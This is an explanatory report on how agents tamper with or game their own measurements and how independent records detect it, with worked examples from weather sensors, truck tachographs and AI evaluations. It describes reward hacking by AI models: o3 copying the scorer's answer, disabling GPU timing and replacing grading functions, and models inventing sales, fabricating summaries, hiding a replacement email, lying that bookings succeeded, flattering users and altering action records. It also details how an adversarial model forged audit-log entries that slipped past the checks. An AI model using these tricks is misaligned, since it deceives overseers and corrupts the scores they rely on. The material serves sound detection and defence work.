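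The scripted logins are input tampering, like the fake diamonds, even though the login server reported its sessions accurately. Everitt and colleagues define input tampering by how observations relate to the features of the world that matter for the task. Their example is a picture placed in front of a camera. The camera still records what is in front of it, but the image no longer indicates what the designers wanted to know. Similarly, a login no longer indicates that a customer is staying once the agent can produce logins by itself.

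The distinction also affects how the company can test each part. A reward function takes a string of bits as input, so an engineer can run it on any number of invented files and check the scores. The relationship between the world and the observation takes a state of the world as input. An engineer can't feed invented states of the world to a login server, so the company has to test that relationship by checking real cases.

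An agent that shares its observations with the reward function has a reason to keep them accurate, because corrupting them would also deprive it of information it needs. It no longer has that reason when it and the reward function observe the world separately. The subscription agent keeps its own notes on which customers are active, so 120 fake logins on the official counter don't interfere with its planning.

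If a diagram shows no path from the agent's actions through a step to the reward, the company can rule out that step. A path means that tampering is possible but not certain, since an arrow shows only that one thing can depend on another. Ruling out a step is reliable only if the diagram includes every relevant arrow. Someone who forgets that the agent can edit a shared software library will leave out an arrow and rule out a step the agent can tamper with.

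### Splitting a rise in the reading

The causal question has a numerical version. Let Y be the number of customers who are staying, and let θ stand for everything else that affects the count, including the counter, the 30-day rule and any scripts. The reading is f(Y, θ). Suppose that 640 customers would have stayed without the agent, and that its guides and emails persuaded 60 more. Write θ_0 for the measurement as the company designed it and θ_1 for the measurement with the login script running. The reading rose by 180, from 640 to 820, and the rise splits into two parts:

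f(700, θ_1) − f(640, θ_0) = [f(700, θ_0) − f(640, θ_0)] + [f(700, θ_1) − f(700, θ_0)] = 60 + 120

The 60 is the rise the agent would have produced by affecting customers alone. The 120 is the further rise when we hold the customers' decisions fixed and switch on the script. If the company rewards the agent in proportion to the total rise, the reward will be three times what the improvement alone would earn.

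A randomized experiment does not by itself separate real retention from fake logins. Suppose the company gives the agent 1,000 randomly chosen accounts and leaves another 1,000 alone. It records 820 retained accounts in the agent's group and about 640 in the other, and correctly concludes that the agent raised the count by about 180. But that rise includes accounts that count as retained only because the agent faked logins. Randomization rules out explanations such as a good season for subscriptions, but not tampering.

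To separate the routes, the company has to block one of them or measure the outcome another way. For a month, it could stop the agent from opening customer sessions but let it keep sending emails. If the count dropped from 820 to about 700, the roughly 120 missing accounts would be hard to explain as satisfied customers. This test can fail if the agent has another way to produce logins that nobody has thought of. The agent might also notice the restriction and change its behavior in other ways, which would make the comparison less reliable.

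### Cases that the test does not settle

Suppose the agent sends dormant customers a message warning that they will lose their saved files unless they log in by Friday. A hundred people log in, download their files and never return. The agent did not change any software or fake any sessions, but the count rose by 100 while the number of customers staying did not change. This is as bad as the script under the causal test.

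A harmless reminder can look similar. Suppose 20 loyal customers are on holiday and have not logged in for 30 days, so the counter wrongly counts them as lost. The agent sends them a newsletter, and they log in. The count again rises while the outcome stays the same, but it is now more accurate.

Everitt and colleagues allow for such cases by defining input tampering as changing the relationship between observations and the task beyond its "intended range of variation". A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, and nobody would object. The designers have to decide where the range ends. Similarly, the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning doesn't mark any part of the world as the reward function, so someone has to specify which part it is and how the agent may affect it. It would help the company to write these rules down before the agent starts, because a newsletter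 and a warning about lost files are easy to confuse once the results look good.

Some misleading rises involve no tampering. Suppose the company's rule has always counted anyone who logs in, whether or not they pay, and the agent moves 120 customers who wanted to cancel onto a free plan. These people do log in, so they count under the rule. Everitt and colleagues would call this gaming a badly specified reward function, which they treat as a separate problem from tampering. If the company cares about paying customers, the causal test still detects the problem, because the reading went up and the number of paying customers did not. But securing every step in the table would not have prevented it, so the company has to fix the rule.

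### Removing the incentive

Everitt and colleagues doubt that taking away an agent's access to an open step will be enough as agents become more capable. They do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to "scale indefinitely", since a capable enough agent may find a way around most defenses. They instead look for designs that give an agent nothing to gain from tampering.

To protect the reward function, they propose an agent that judges its plans by its current reward function. Changing the 30-day rule next week would then gain the agent nothing, because it scores next week's results by today's rule. But such an agent may also resist legitimate corrections. In the grid world, one version avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks, because it foresees that a correction would lead it to stop. Another version plans as though all its later choices will follow the current reward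 function, so it has no reason to avoid the correction and ends up collecting diamonds.

Protecting the inputs is harder. A reward function that takes in the agent's whole history of actions and observations could in principle reward only the right behavior, but the designers would need to recognize that behavior in advance. The paper's more promising suggestion, which builds on earlier work by Bill Hibbard, is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its raw observations. The subscription agent knows that it opened 120 sessions itself, so a reward based on its beliefs about customers would not count them. This works only if the agent's observations sometimes reveal how the task is really going and the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

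These results describe what an agent has reason to do under stated assumptions. Everitt and colleagues left practical training methods based on the designs to later work. An operator of an existing agent still has to work through the table.

### The Paris temperature readings of April 2026

A suspected case of write-time manipulation from 2026 involves an automated weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris, run by the French weather service, Météo-France. Until April 2026, Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world events, used the station's readings to settle bets on the highest temperature in Paris on a given day.

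The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports that the temperature reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon of 15 April, fell to 16.9°C, then jumped to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. A similar rise of about 4°C had occurred on the evening of 6 April. Each spike set the day's highest temperature, which decided the bets.

The two days' contracts attracted about $1.4 million in bets, with more than twice the usual volume on each. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) describes one anonymous trader who bet $119 that the temperature would pass 64°F (about 18°C) on 15 April and made a profit of $21,398. Reports of the winnings on 6 April differ. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, puts one user's winnings at $14,000,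 while Euronews (2026) reported a profit of almost €30,000.

Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, flagged both spikes to Météo-France. So did Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose firm certifies insurance policies that pay out when the weather meets set conditions. He was already watching the airport station for his clients and noticed that humidity had also plunged around the time of the second spike.

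The humidity reading helps locate the problem on the path. Warming air from 16.9°C to 21.9°C without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter, for instance from 60% to 44%. We would therefore expect a sudden drop in humidity if the air around the instruments really warmed. Such a drop is harder to explain if someone only changed the temperature figure in a computer. But we cannot distinguish a heater from a burst of warm weather by humidity alone.

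NPR cites an analysis by the firm Bubblemaps, which found that no other station in the area had recorded the jump. Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) reports that other stations showed nothing similar to the spike on 6 April. A warm front would probably have reached more than one station. The readings suggest a heat source close to the sensor, but they do not identify it or show that anyone put it there on purpose.

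People on weather and betting forums guessed that someone had used a hair dryer or a lighter on the sensor. Getting close enough would not have been hard. Clubic describes a one-meter-high fence beside a public road, with no camera covering the area. After the suspicions arose, someone fitted a small padlock to the sensor's shelter.

If someone did use a hair dryer, the thermometer may have correctly measured the heated air, and both a signature made inside the sensor and a hash chain over its readings would have verified. Such a signature could have exposed a change made to the figure between the sensor and the database. Whether cryptography would have helped therefore depends on how any tampering was done, which investigators had not made public. Météo-France told DL News that it had filed a police complaint based on "physical findings" about one of its instruments and an analysis of the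 sensor data. The complaint alleges tampering with an automated data processing system, which does not identify the method.

The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May 2026. When France's gambling regulator, the ANJ, ordered internet providers to block Polymarket in July, its *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) said only that weather sensors "may have been hacked". Polymarket replied that it was talking to the prosecutors. No one had publicly confirmed a cause by then.

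The causal test is much easier to apply in Paris than at the subscription company. A bettor can't warm the city, so any influence a bettor has on the reading is tampering. The operator of a weather station can keep everyone with a stake in the reading away from the station. The subscription company can't do that, because its agent has to deal with the same customers whose logins it counts.

On 19 April, Polymarket stopped using the suspect sensor to settle its Paris bets and switched to a station at another airport, Le Bourget. The new bets still depended on a single instrument. Clubic quotes the podcast host Aakash Gupta, who objected that the site had replaced one exposed data point with another that had the same level of security, and that the market has no internal way to check a corrupted source against reality.

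## What AI agents have done to their own measurements

AI agents have changed their own measurements. Most of the documented cases come from programming tasks, where the scoring software is often in the same workspace as the agent's code. Researchers usually call this reward hacking, a loose term for getting a high score without doing the intended work, whether by tampering with a measurement or by exploiting a badly chosen one.

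### How o3 beat its graders

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes some of the best-known cases. METR, an organization that tests AI models, gave software and AI research tasks to o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

In one task, o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). The scorer worked out the correct answer, ran o3's kernel, timed it and compared the outputs. Instead of doing any work on the GPU, o3's code searched the running scorer for the answer the scorer had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled synchronization, the step in which the main program waits for the GPU to finish. Without that step, a timer can stop before the work is done.

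In another case, o3 returned an object that counted as equal to anything the scorer compared it with. On a set of programming-contest problems, o3 replaced the grading function with one that always reported success, and submitted a trivial program for each problem. In the table, these tricks fall on the path from event to record.

| What o3 did | Step it changed | What an intact log would store |
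|---|---|---|
| Returned the scorer's own answer | Event | "Output is correct" |
| Disabled the wait for the GPU | Sensor (the timer) | A time close to zero |
| Redefined equality | Calculation | "All values match" |
| Replaced the grading function | Sensor (the test script) | "Accuracy 100%" |

To see what a perfect log would have done with the timer, suppose that an honest kernel takes 5 milliseconds. The scorer reads the clock, starts the kernel, waits for the GPU and reads the clock again, and the two readings differ by 5.00 ms. With the wait disabled, they might differ by only 0.02 ms. Under Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the data for the entry would be

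D_j = (task: kernel; output correct: yes; time: 0.02 ms)

This entry would pass verification, just as a false login count would. If the company rewarded speed, o3 would get credit for a program 250 times faster than the legitimate one. The entry is accurate in a narrow sense, since the output matched and 0.02 ms passed between the two clock readings.

A log that also kept the submitted code would be more useful, because o3 described the shortcut in a comment at the top of its program.

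### Why the rates differ so much

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, the rate was more than 43 times as high, or about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually reward hacked in every run. METR tested an earlier version of o3 than the one OpenAI released.

The most likely reason is that o3 could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted o3 to consider doing so. METR adds that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder, and that the software around the model was different.

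The two counts also came from different methods. On RE-Bench, METR staff looked for suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found hacking. Looking for high scores doesn't work on HCAST, where many tasks are pass or fail, so METR had another model flag suspicious runs for people to review. When staff tried both methods on one set of runs from an older Claude model, each method missed cases that the other found, so the true HCAST rate could be well above 0.7%.

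A more recent benchmark, *OWE-Bench* (2026), fits the explanation about access. Its agents work on long engineering tasks without seeing how they will be graded. Reviewers found attempts to exploit the grading in 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3%, across fourteen models. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score, because the grader uses its own clean copy of the source code and the checks. Eight attempts of other kinds earned some reward, which the researchers then set to zero. The highest rate of attempts, 5.3%, came from a model in the middle of the ranking, so the behavior was not limited to weak models.

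### Comparing reported scores with true ones

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) presents a benchmark that calculates a trusted score alongside the one the agent's workspace reports. An agent gets a fresh workspace with training code, test data and an evaluation script, and proposes edits to improve a machine-learning model. The three tasks are predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative.

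The benchmark separates two ways to cheat. In evaluator tampering, the agent edits the script that computes or reports the score, which changes the sensor or the calculation on the measurement path. In data leakage, the training code reads the test data, which contaminates an input on that path because the model can learn the answers in advance.

Comparing the reported score with the trusted one can expose tampering but not leakage. If a model memorizes the answers to all 100 test questions, the trusted script will also give it 100%, because the model does answer them all correctly. Atinafu and Cohen therefore log which files the training code opens.

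Researchers tested four sets of restrictions, first with a scripted attacker that always tried both kinds of cheating, then with ordinary agents asked only to improve the score.

| Restrictions | Scripted attack | Ordinary agents that compromised the score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tampering and leakage both succeed | 50% |
| Trusted copy of the evaluator computes the score | Only leakage succeeds | 0% |
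| Training code cannot read test data | Only tampering succeeds | 50% |
| Both | Neither succeeds | 0% |

The scripted results come from 120 runs per model under each set of restrictions, and the results for ordinary agents come from 240. In control runs, where the agent changed nothing, the detectors raised no false alarms. But the reported and trusted scores still disagreed in 7 of 120 unrestricted control runs with one model and 4 of 120 with the other, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove tampering.

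The 50% figure is weak evidence about today's agents because the two models tested, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, are small and old. The figure also counts any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, whatever the reason. The rate was exactly half on both models, and each of two agent designs supplied half of the runs, so one design could have always edited the script while the other never did. The results for the restrictions are more useful because they show that blocking one kind of cheating leaves the other open.

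The ordinary agents never tried to read the test data, but other agents have looked up answers. NIST, the US standards institute, cites a case where the evaluation company Scale AI caught models using search tools to find benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked a site that hosted many of the benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%.

### What makes gaming more or less common

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested a wider range of behavior. They count an action as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly. Their eight settings include several that resemble office work:

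- **Sales:** The agent records its own sales and is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter. It can reach the quota only by entering an invalid sale, such as one that belongs to a colleague.
- **Data entry:** One of the task files is empty, and the checker looks only for an answer in the right format. The agent can pass by making one up. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checker and then summarized an article that did not exist.
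- **Customer service:** The agent must give every customer a link for rating its work. It can improve its average by leaving the link out when the customer is angry.

In the remaining settings, an agent can hide an email recommending its replacement, write code to satisfy an incorrect test (in an easy and a hard version), or choose a bad multiple-choice answer because it carries a high reward (also in two versions).

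The customer-service case shows how an agent can distort a measurement without falsifying any reading, by choosing which customers are sampled. Suppose 50 happy customers would each give 5 stars and 50 angry ones would each give 1, for an average of 3. If the agent withholds the link from 20 of the angry customers, the remaining 80 ratings average 3.5.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested leading models, and all of them gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 gamed most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

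To study the effect of reinforcement learning, the researchers compared four pairs of open models, such as DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1. In each pair, the second model was the first with further training, including reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170% (a rise from 10% to 13.2% of runs would be a 32% increase). The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. This pattern makes sense if models carry habits over from training, because all of them had trained on coding problems with automatic checks.

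Part of the increase may come from greater ability, because some earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. The researchers had no access to the training runs of the leading commercial models, so they could not tell whether those models had learned particular exploits or a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. Every model gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of the six. Each model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming.

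Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried two changes to the instructions. One gave the agent a way out of an impossible task. In the data-entry setting, this cut gaming to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model, but it worked less well on the coding problems. The other explicitly forbade the exploit they were measuring. It lowered the average rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Invalid sales nearly disappeared, while the coding rates changed much less. An operator would probably see a smaller benefit, because nobody can list every exploit in advance.

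### Outcomes that depend on people

The subscription company's agent works with customers, so it could raise its score by influencing them. The clearest experimental evidence on this comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, to earn positive feedback from users simulated by other language models.

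In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool returned an error. The simulated user could not see the error and tended to give bad feedback when told about it. After training, the model often lied that the booking had succeeded, and the feedback accurately recorded the satisfaction of a user who believed it.

In a therapy setting, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior, such as drug use, when users rewarded it for doing so. Even when only 2% of users would reward such replies, the model identified them from hints in their background and treated the rest appropriately. A company that looked only at average behavior could easily miss the problem.

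These experiments show that training on feedback can cause manipulation when manipulation earns a higher score, but they don't measure how often real users would reward it. The researchers chose settings where they expected problems, and they admit that one of the four was unrealistic. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found in lower-stakes tests with real people that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead their evaluators.

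A related problem affected real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and reinforced their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings recorded what users liked, which was a poor guide to what helped them. The company thought the new reward had probably contributed to the problem, along with other changes made at the same time. Before the release, a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

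Meta has trained chat models for engagement on a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of a social chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In week-long randomized trials, seven of the eight versions tested on the public increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of its depth. The trials are good evidence that the new models caused people to engage more. But engagement is a measurement, like the login count, and a rise in it doesn't establish that people were better off. It isn't evidence of manipulation either. Nie and colleagues relied mainly on trained annotators' preferences because signals from users were noisy, and they describe using those signals in reinforcement learning as an open question.

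These works give fairly strong evidence that training a model on people's reactions can teach it to influence them in harmful ways. They give much weaker evidence about how often this happens in commercial products, and none documents a deployed agent that manipulated particular customers to improve a business metric.

### Intent, persistence or unclear tasks

Models often have enough information to recognize that they are cheating. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the kernel task followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks, it consistently said its actions were acceptable.

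*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar signs in seven more recent agents. It gave them prediction tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the score on a public test but failed on a hidden one. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in the training and test data, so an agent could look up a value instead of predicting it. The judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. For six of the seven agents, at least 88% of the clear cases contained some sign that the agent was aware of the shortcut.

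That awareness doesn't always include knowing that the shortcut is wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its clear cases and questioned its validity in 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the shortcut's validity in 34.7% of its clear cases but submitted the solution anyway. The 57.1% also includes some runs without deliberate cheating, because the judges were instructed to count ordinary optimization that happened to exploit the flaw.

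A model's written reasoning is also uncertain evidence of intent. Williams and colleagues found that their trained models usually justified harmful replies as good for the user. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Hiding evidence would be a stronger sign of intent than taking a shortcut, but o3 usually described its tricks openly. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents in a July 2026 incident tried to alter records of their actions, though investigators did not see them change the source transcripts.

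Persistence explains some of the cheating. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user repeatedly ask coding agents to improve their public score on a task when the answers were in the workspace. The agents exploited those answers in 403 of 1,326 runs (about 30%). In a separate comparison, stronger user pressure moved the average first exploit from about round 20 to round 4. The gains from giving agents a way out of impossible tasks also suggest that some agents cheat because they keep going when they should stop.

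The evidence is mixed on whether unclear instructions explain the cheating. Chen and colleagues reduced exploitation from 100% to 8.3% in one test by adding an explicit warning, which suggests that many of those agents had not treated the answers as off limits. But when Prasad and colleagues warned agents about the kinds of shortcut the researchers had planted, the rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the RE-Bench task where METR tried it. When the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts. METR had also paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for better scores, and knew of only one who cheated in a similar way, which suggests that the tasks themselves were not the main problem.

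A reader can decide whether to trust a score without settling whether the agent meant to cheat. NIST defines cheating by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, because such a solution makes the result misleading whatever the model understood. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. Clearer instructions should fix a misunderstanding, and a way to report failure may help an agent that keeps trying when it cannot complete the task. But o3 still planned to cheat in most runs when METR added a line to the task telling it not to. The score for such an agent has to come from something the agent cannot change.

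## Adding records and measurements the agent does not control

An operator who cannot rely on an agent's own record can add protection in three places. A sensor can sign its readings, which protects them on the way to the log. A second writer outside the agent's control can keep its own record of the same events, which exposes omissions and invented entries in the record kept by the agent's software. The operator can also measure the outcome in other ways or send someone to inspect it. Inspection costs the most per case, but it can reveal that a script produced 120 logins that the login server recorded accurately.

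### What a signature at the sensor protects

Trucks in the European Union carry tachographs, which record when a driver drives and rests. The law limits driving hours, so a driver who wants to keep going has a reason to make driving look like rest. In a digital tachograph, a motion sensor touches a moving part of the truck, often in the gearbox, and sends pulses to a vehicle unit that stores the record. The sensors are cryptographically protected, but some drivers have found ways around them.

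The Joint Research Centre's *Digital Tachograph* (2017), a security standard from the European Commission's research service, requires the motion sensor to prove its identity to the vehicle unit during pairing, preserve the integrity of the motion data it sends, and detect physical tampering. The two devices share secret keys, so the protection works more like a message authentication code than a public signature. Someone who splices into the cable and injects false pulses doesn't have the keys, so the vehicle unit can detect the change.

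This protection begins only after the sensor has turned movement into a signal. A driver in the Spanish province of A Coruña interfered before that point. According to trans.info's *Lorry ‘rested’ while driving*, police saw the truck moving, pulled it over and found that its tachograph was recording rest. A magnet was stuck to the pulse generator near the gearbox. When a technical center tested the truck with the magnet in place, the tachograph recorded rest while the truck moved. It worked normally without the magnet.

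A hash chain over that record would have passed verification, because the vehicle unit stored the data it received. The officers knew the record was false because they had watched the truck drive past.

Other drivers have unscrewed the sensor and mounted it in a box that imitates a gearbox. The driver can then make the box turn slowly or stop, and the sensor encrypts the false pulses just as it would real ones.

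### Adding a second source of motion

*Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* added two requirements for tachographs installed from October 2012. The motion sensor had to either be immune to magnetic fields or react to them so that the vehicle unit recorded a fault. The vehicle unit also had to compare the motion sensor's data with at least one independent source of information about the truck's movement.

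Comparing the motion sensor's data with a satellite receiver's can catch tricks that nobody has listed, while making the sensor immune to magnets stops one known trick. For example, a box that imitates a gearbox would fool the motion sensor, but the satellite receiver would still show the truck moving along the highway.

How much the comparison detects depends on which conflicts must be logged. The regulation required the vehicle unit to log a conflict when the motion sensor showed zero speed and another source showed movement for more than a minute. Logging a conflict between two different nonzero speeds was optional. If a device removed one in ten of the motion sensor's pulses, a truck traveling at 100 km/h would appear to travel at 90 km/h, and the unit would not have to log the conflict. The driver could hide speeding this way, but not driving time.

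Someone also has to check the conflicts. The European Commission required the vehicle unit to store details of the longest conflict on each of the last ten days that had one, and of the five longest in the past year. It excluded conflicts from the driver's card, so an inspector who reads only the card will not see them.

The EU repealed this regulation in 2014, but newer "smart" tachographs still need a second source, for which they use satellite positioning. Under the 2016 rules, a smart tachograph does not log a motion conflict while it has no satellite position. It logs the missing position as a separate event, but only after more than three hours of accumulated driving. If a driver blocks the satellite signal and also stops the motion sensor, the tachograph may not count any driving, so it may never reach the three-hour threshold.

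The second source, satellite positioning, can also be faked. According to a later regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the EU required smart tachographs to authenticate positions from its Galileo satellites while the authentication service was still in public testing. Authentication should stop someone from inventing satellite messages, but it may not stop them from relaying genuine signals from a depot to a truck elsewhere, just as the motion sensor's key doesn't stop someone from interfering with the sensor using a magnet.

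Two accurate sources of motion data can show that the truck moved, but not who drove it. The tachograph identifies the driver by a card, so if a driver uses a colleague's card, the motion data is correct but the hours are recorded under the wrong person's name. The 2009 regulation called for an electronic exchange between countries to stop drivers from holding several valid cards.

All this costs much more than a chip that can encrypt. Manufacturers have to pass a security certification, workshops have to pair and inspect the devices, and police have to stop trucks. The person with a motive to cheat must not control the keys, the sensor's software or the sensor's surroundings. It is hard to keep the surroundings out of that person's control when they drive the truck.

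The subscription company could protect logins by requiring each one to be signed with a key stored on the customer's phone. An agent with administrator rights could then no longer open sessions by script, unless its rights also let it register new phones. Some customers would find the extra step annoying, and the company would have to help those who lost their phones. The agent could still get customers to log in by warning them about lost files, and those logins would carry valid signatures.

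### A ledger outside the harness

A coding agent's harness writes its own log, so a signature from the harness adds little. Dai and colleagues altered a harness to write false entries, and its own hash chain accepted them. They therefore built a second writer outside the harness.

A harness has to call the model and act on its environment, and the researchers recorded it at both points. Each message to or from the model went through a logging proxy, a program that forwards messages and keeps a copy. Another program logged every process that started and every file that changed on the agent's machine. These entries formed a ledger that was itself hash-chained, and a public service timestamped it. A third program copied the harness's record as the harness wrote it, so any later edit would make the record differ from the copy.

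The ledger and the record have different formats. Dai and colleagues split each record into units, where a unit is one passage of model text, the arguments of one tool call or the output of one tool. If L is the set of units in the ledger and R is the set in the record, two checks compare them:

- The **query** finds units in L that are missing from R. These are omissions.
- The **reverse check** finds units in R that are missing from L. These are inventions, or genuine units that someone has rewritten.

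Suppose a test run printed "49 passed, 1 failed" but the record reads "50 passed." The reverse check flags the record because "50 passed" does not appear in the ledger.

Financial auditors also work in both directions, as Zhao and colleagues point out. They check entries in the books against outside evidence to test whether the recorded events happened, and they look in the books for events found in outside evidence to test whether the books are complete.

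The reverse check needs exemptions because some units in an honest record, such as an error message that the harness writes itself, never pass through the proxy. Dai and colleagues defined these exemptions by a unit's position and type, never by its wording. They dropped a draft exemption for particular error phrases because an attacker could have put those phrases in a false entry.

The comparison is mechanical because extra evidence did little to help readers. When the researchers gave the ledger to the three AI models that had read the records, the models' success rate at naming the software fault changed by at most two percentage points on the main set of runs. The researchers did not ask the models to look for alterations using the ledger.

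### How well the comparison worked

The most convincing test used 84 runs of GPT-5.5 on three harnesses (aider, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent). Dai and colleagues finalized every rule and exemption before the first run. A script then made altered copies of 66 records, with one change in each copy, and the checks examined each record on its own, as an auditor would.

| Change to the record | Altered copies | Found by the checks |
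|---|---|---|
| A unit removed | 30 | 29 |
| A unit rewritten | 17 | 16 |
| A unit invented | 19 | 19 |
| Total | 66 | 64 |

The reverse check flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The query correctly flagged 15 of them because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from each.

The reverse check raised no false alarms in 84 records, but with a sample that small, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, at 95% confidence. When the researchers compared 199 records with the ledger from a different task, the check flagged all of them, so its rules were not too loose to catch anything.

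Suppose the managers think there is a 10% chance that someone altered a record. If neither check finds anything, their estimate should fall below 0.5%. If someone only reads the record and finds nothing, it should fall to between 3% and 7%. These figures apply to the kinds of alteration that the script made, on coding tasks of at most seven minutes.

An earlier test better shows what a new user should expect. On 115 altered records from runs driven by DeepSeek V4 Pro, the checks found 109 of the changes. But with only the exemptions named in advance, the reverse check also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Adding exemptions after reading those records reduced this to one. A company that connects a new harness will probably see similar false alarms until it learns what the harness normally writes.

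Dai and colleagues later added two more harnesses, cline and opencode, without changing the rules. The reverse check again flagged none of the 56 unaltered records, and the two checks found 52 of 56 alterations. Those 52 include all eight omissions from opencode's records, but the scoring script they had prepared in advance found only three of these because it could not read opencode's database export properly. They found the other five after decoding the export.

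### Misses and a deliberate attack

In one of the two misses in the main test, the script had changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool output of a mini-swe-agent run. A harness does not need to send its last tool output back to the model, so the text never reached the proxy, and the rules exempted it. The last output of a coding run may well be the final test result, which is the entry most likely to decide a reward. An operator could close this gap by having a separate program run the final tests and save the output.

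Dai and colleagues tested the checks against an adversary that knew how they worked. They gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exemptions and the ledger entries, and asked it to add one false unit to each of 100 records, over two rounds, without being caught.

DeepSeek wrote new text in 65 attempts, and the checks caught all of them. In the other 35, it reused text that the model had produced earlier in the run, and all 35 passed. If an agent once wrote "the tests now pass" and later broke the program again, an attacker could copy the old sentence to the end of the record. The reverse check would accept the copy because it only looked for matching text in the ledger and did not count how many times that text had occurred.

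The researchers' stricter version let each ledger entry match only one unit, but an exemption for repeated messages still let most of the copied sentences through. After the first round, they changed one line to limit that exemption to tool outputs, which a harness may legitimately store twice. The repaired version caught all 50 attempts in the second round, although the attacker knew about the repair. It also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered cline records, where the original version had flagged none.

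### When the harness also misleads the model

So far, the harness has written a false record but passed genuine messages to the model. Dai and colleagues also tried a harness that put false information in the record and gave the model the same false information.

In 14 runs, code added to mini-swe-agent replaced the output whenever the task's main test failed, substituting a message that the test had passed. The false message went into the record and into the harness's next request to the model. That request went through the logging proxy, so the ledger's copy of the model traffic also contained the false result, and comparing it with the record could not reveal the falsification.

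The part of the ledger that covered the machine did reveal it. When a program finishes, it returns a number called an exit code to the operating system, and a test program normally returns zero only if the tests pass. The added code had changed the exit code that the harness received, but the researchers' sandbox kept its own log of every process, which recorded the real exit code. The researchers compared the two and found a mismatch in all 11 runs where a test had failed and the code had replaced the result. The other three runs had no failure to hide. None of 14 ordinary runs showed a mismatch.

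The model fixed the bug anyway in 12 of the 14 runs. In the other two, the program was still broken but was recorded as working. Claude Sonnet 5, reading only the record, correctly judged that the bug remained in both. When the researchers also gave it the ledger, it judged both bugs fixed. Two runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show how a second record can do harm. The ledger repeated the false test result, which a reader could easily mistake for independent confirmation.

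A second writer has to record the event before anyone can falsify it. A second copy of the pulses from the Spanish truck's motion sensor would have matched the first, so comparing the two would not have revealed the manipulation.

Exit codes would not have exposed o3 when it replaced a grading function with one that always reported success, because the replacement would have finished normally. The record, the model traffic and the exit code would all have been consistent. The ledger logs changes to files, so it would contain the edit to the grader, but neither the query nor the reverse check covers such edits. An operator would need a separate rule that flags any change to the files used for scoring.

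### What a second writer needs

The ledger is useful only if the harness cannot write to it or bypass it. In the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, Dai and colleagues placed each harness on an isolated network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no other outside connection succeeded. They also gave the two parts of the ledger separate database accounts, so the part that copied the harness's record could not add entries to the other part.

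The operator who runs the ledger could still rewrite it. To check for this, the researchers asked the model provider for its own stored copies of the messages. All 708 calls from those runs matched the ledger exactly. For cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, but all 426 matched. Where the provider keeps no copy, an outsider has to trust the operator.

The running overhead is low. The proxy added about a millisecond to each call. The ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the harness's record. In the form the researchers used, it needed 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step. The core software was about 230 lines, plus 15 to 26 lines for each record format. Isolating the agent is likely to take more work, especially if its job requires the open internet. A full copy of an agent's messages may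 contain customers' private information, so Zhao and colleagues recommend that a second writer keep only the fields the audit needs and limit who can read them.

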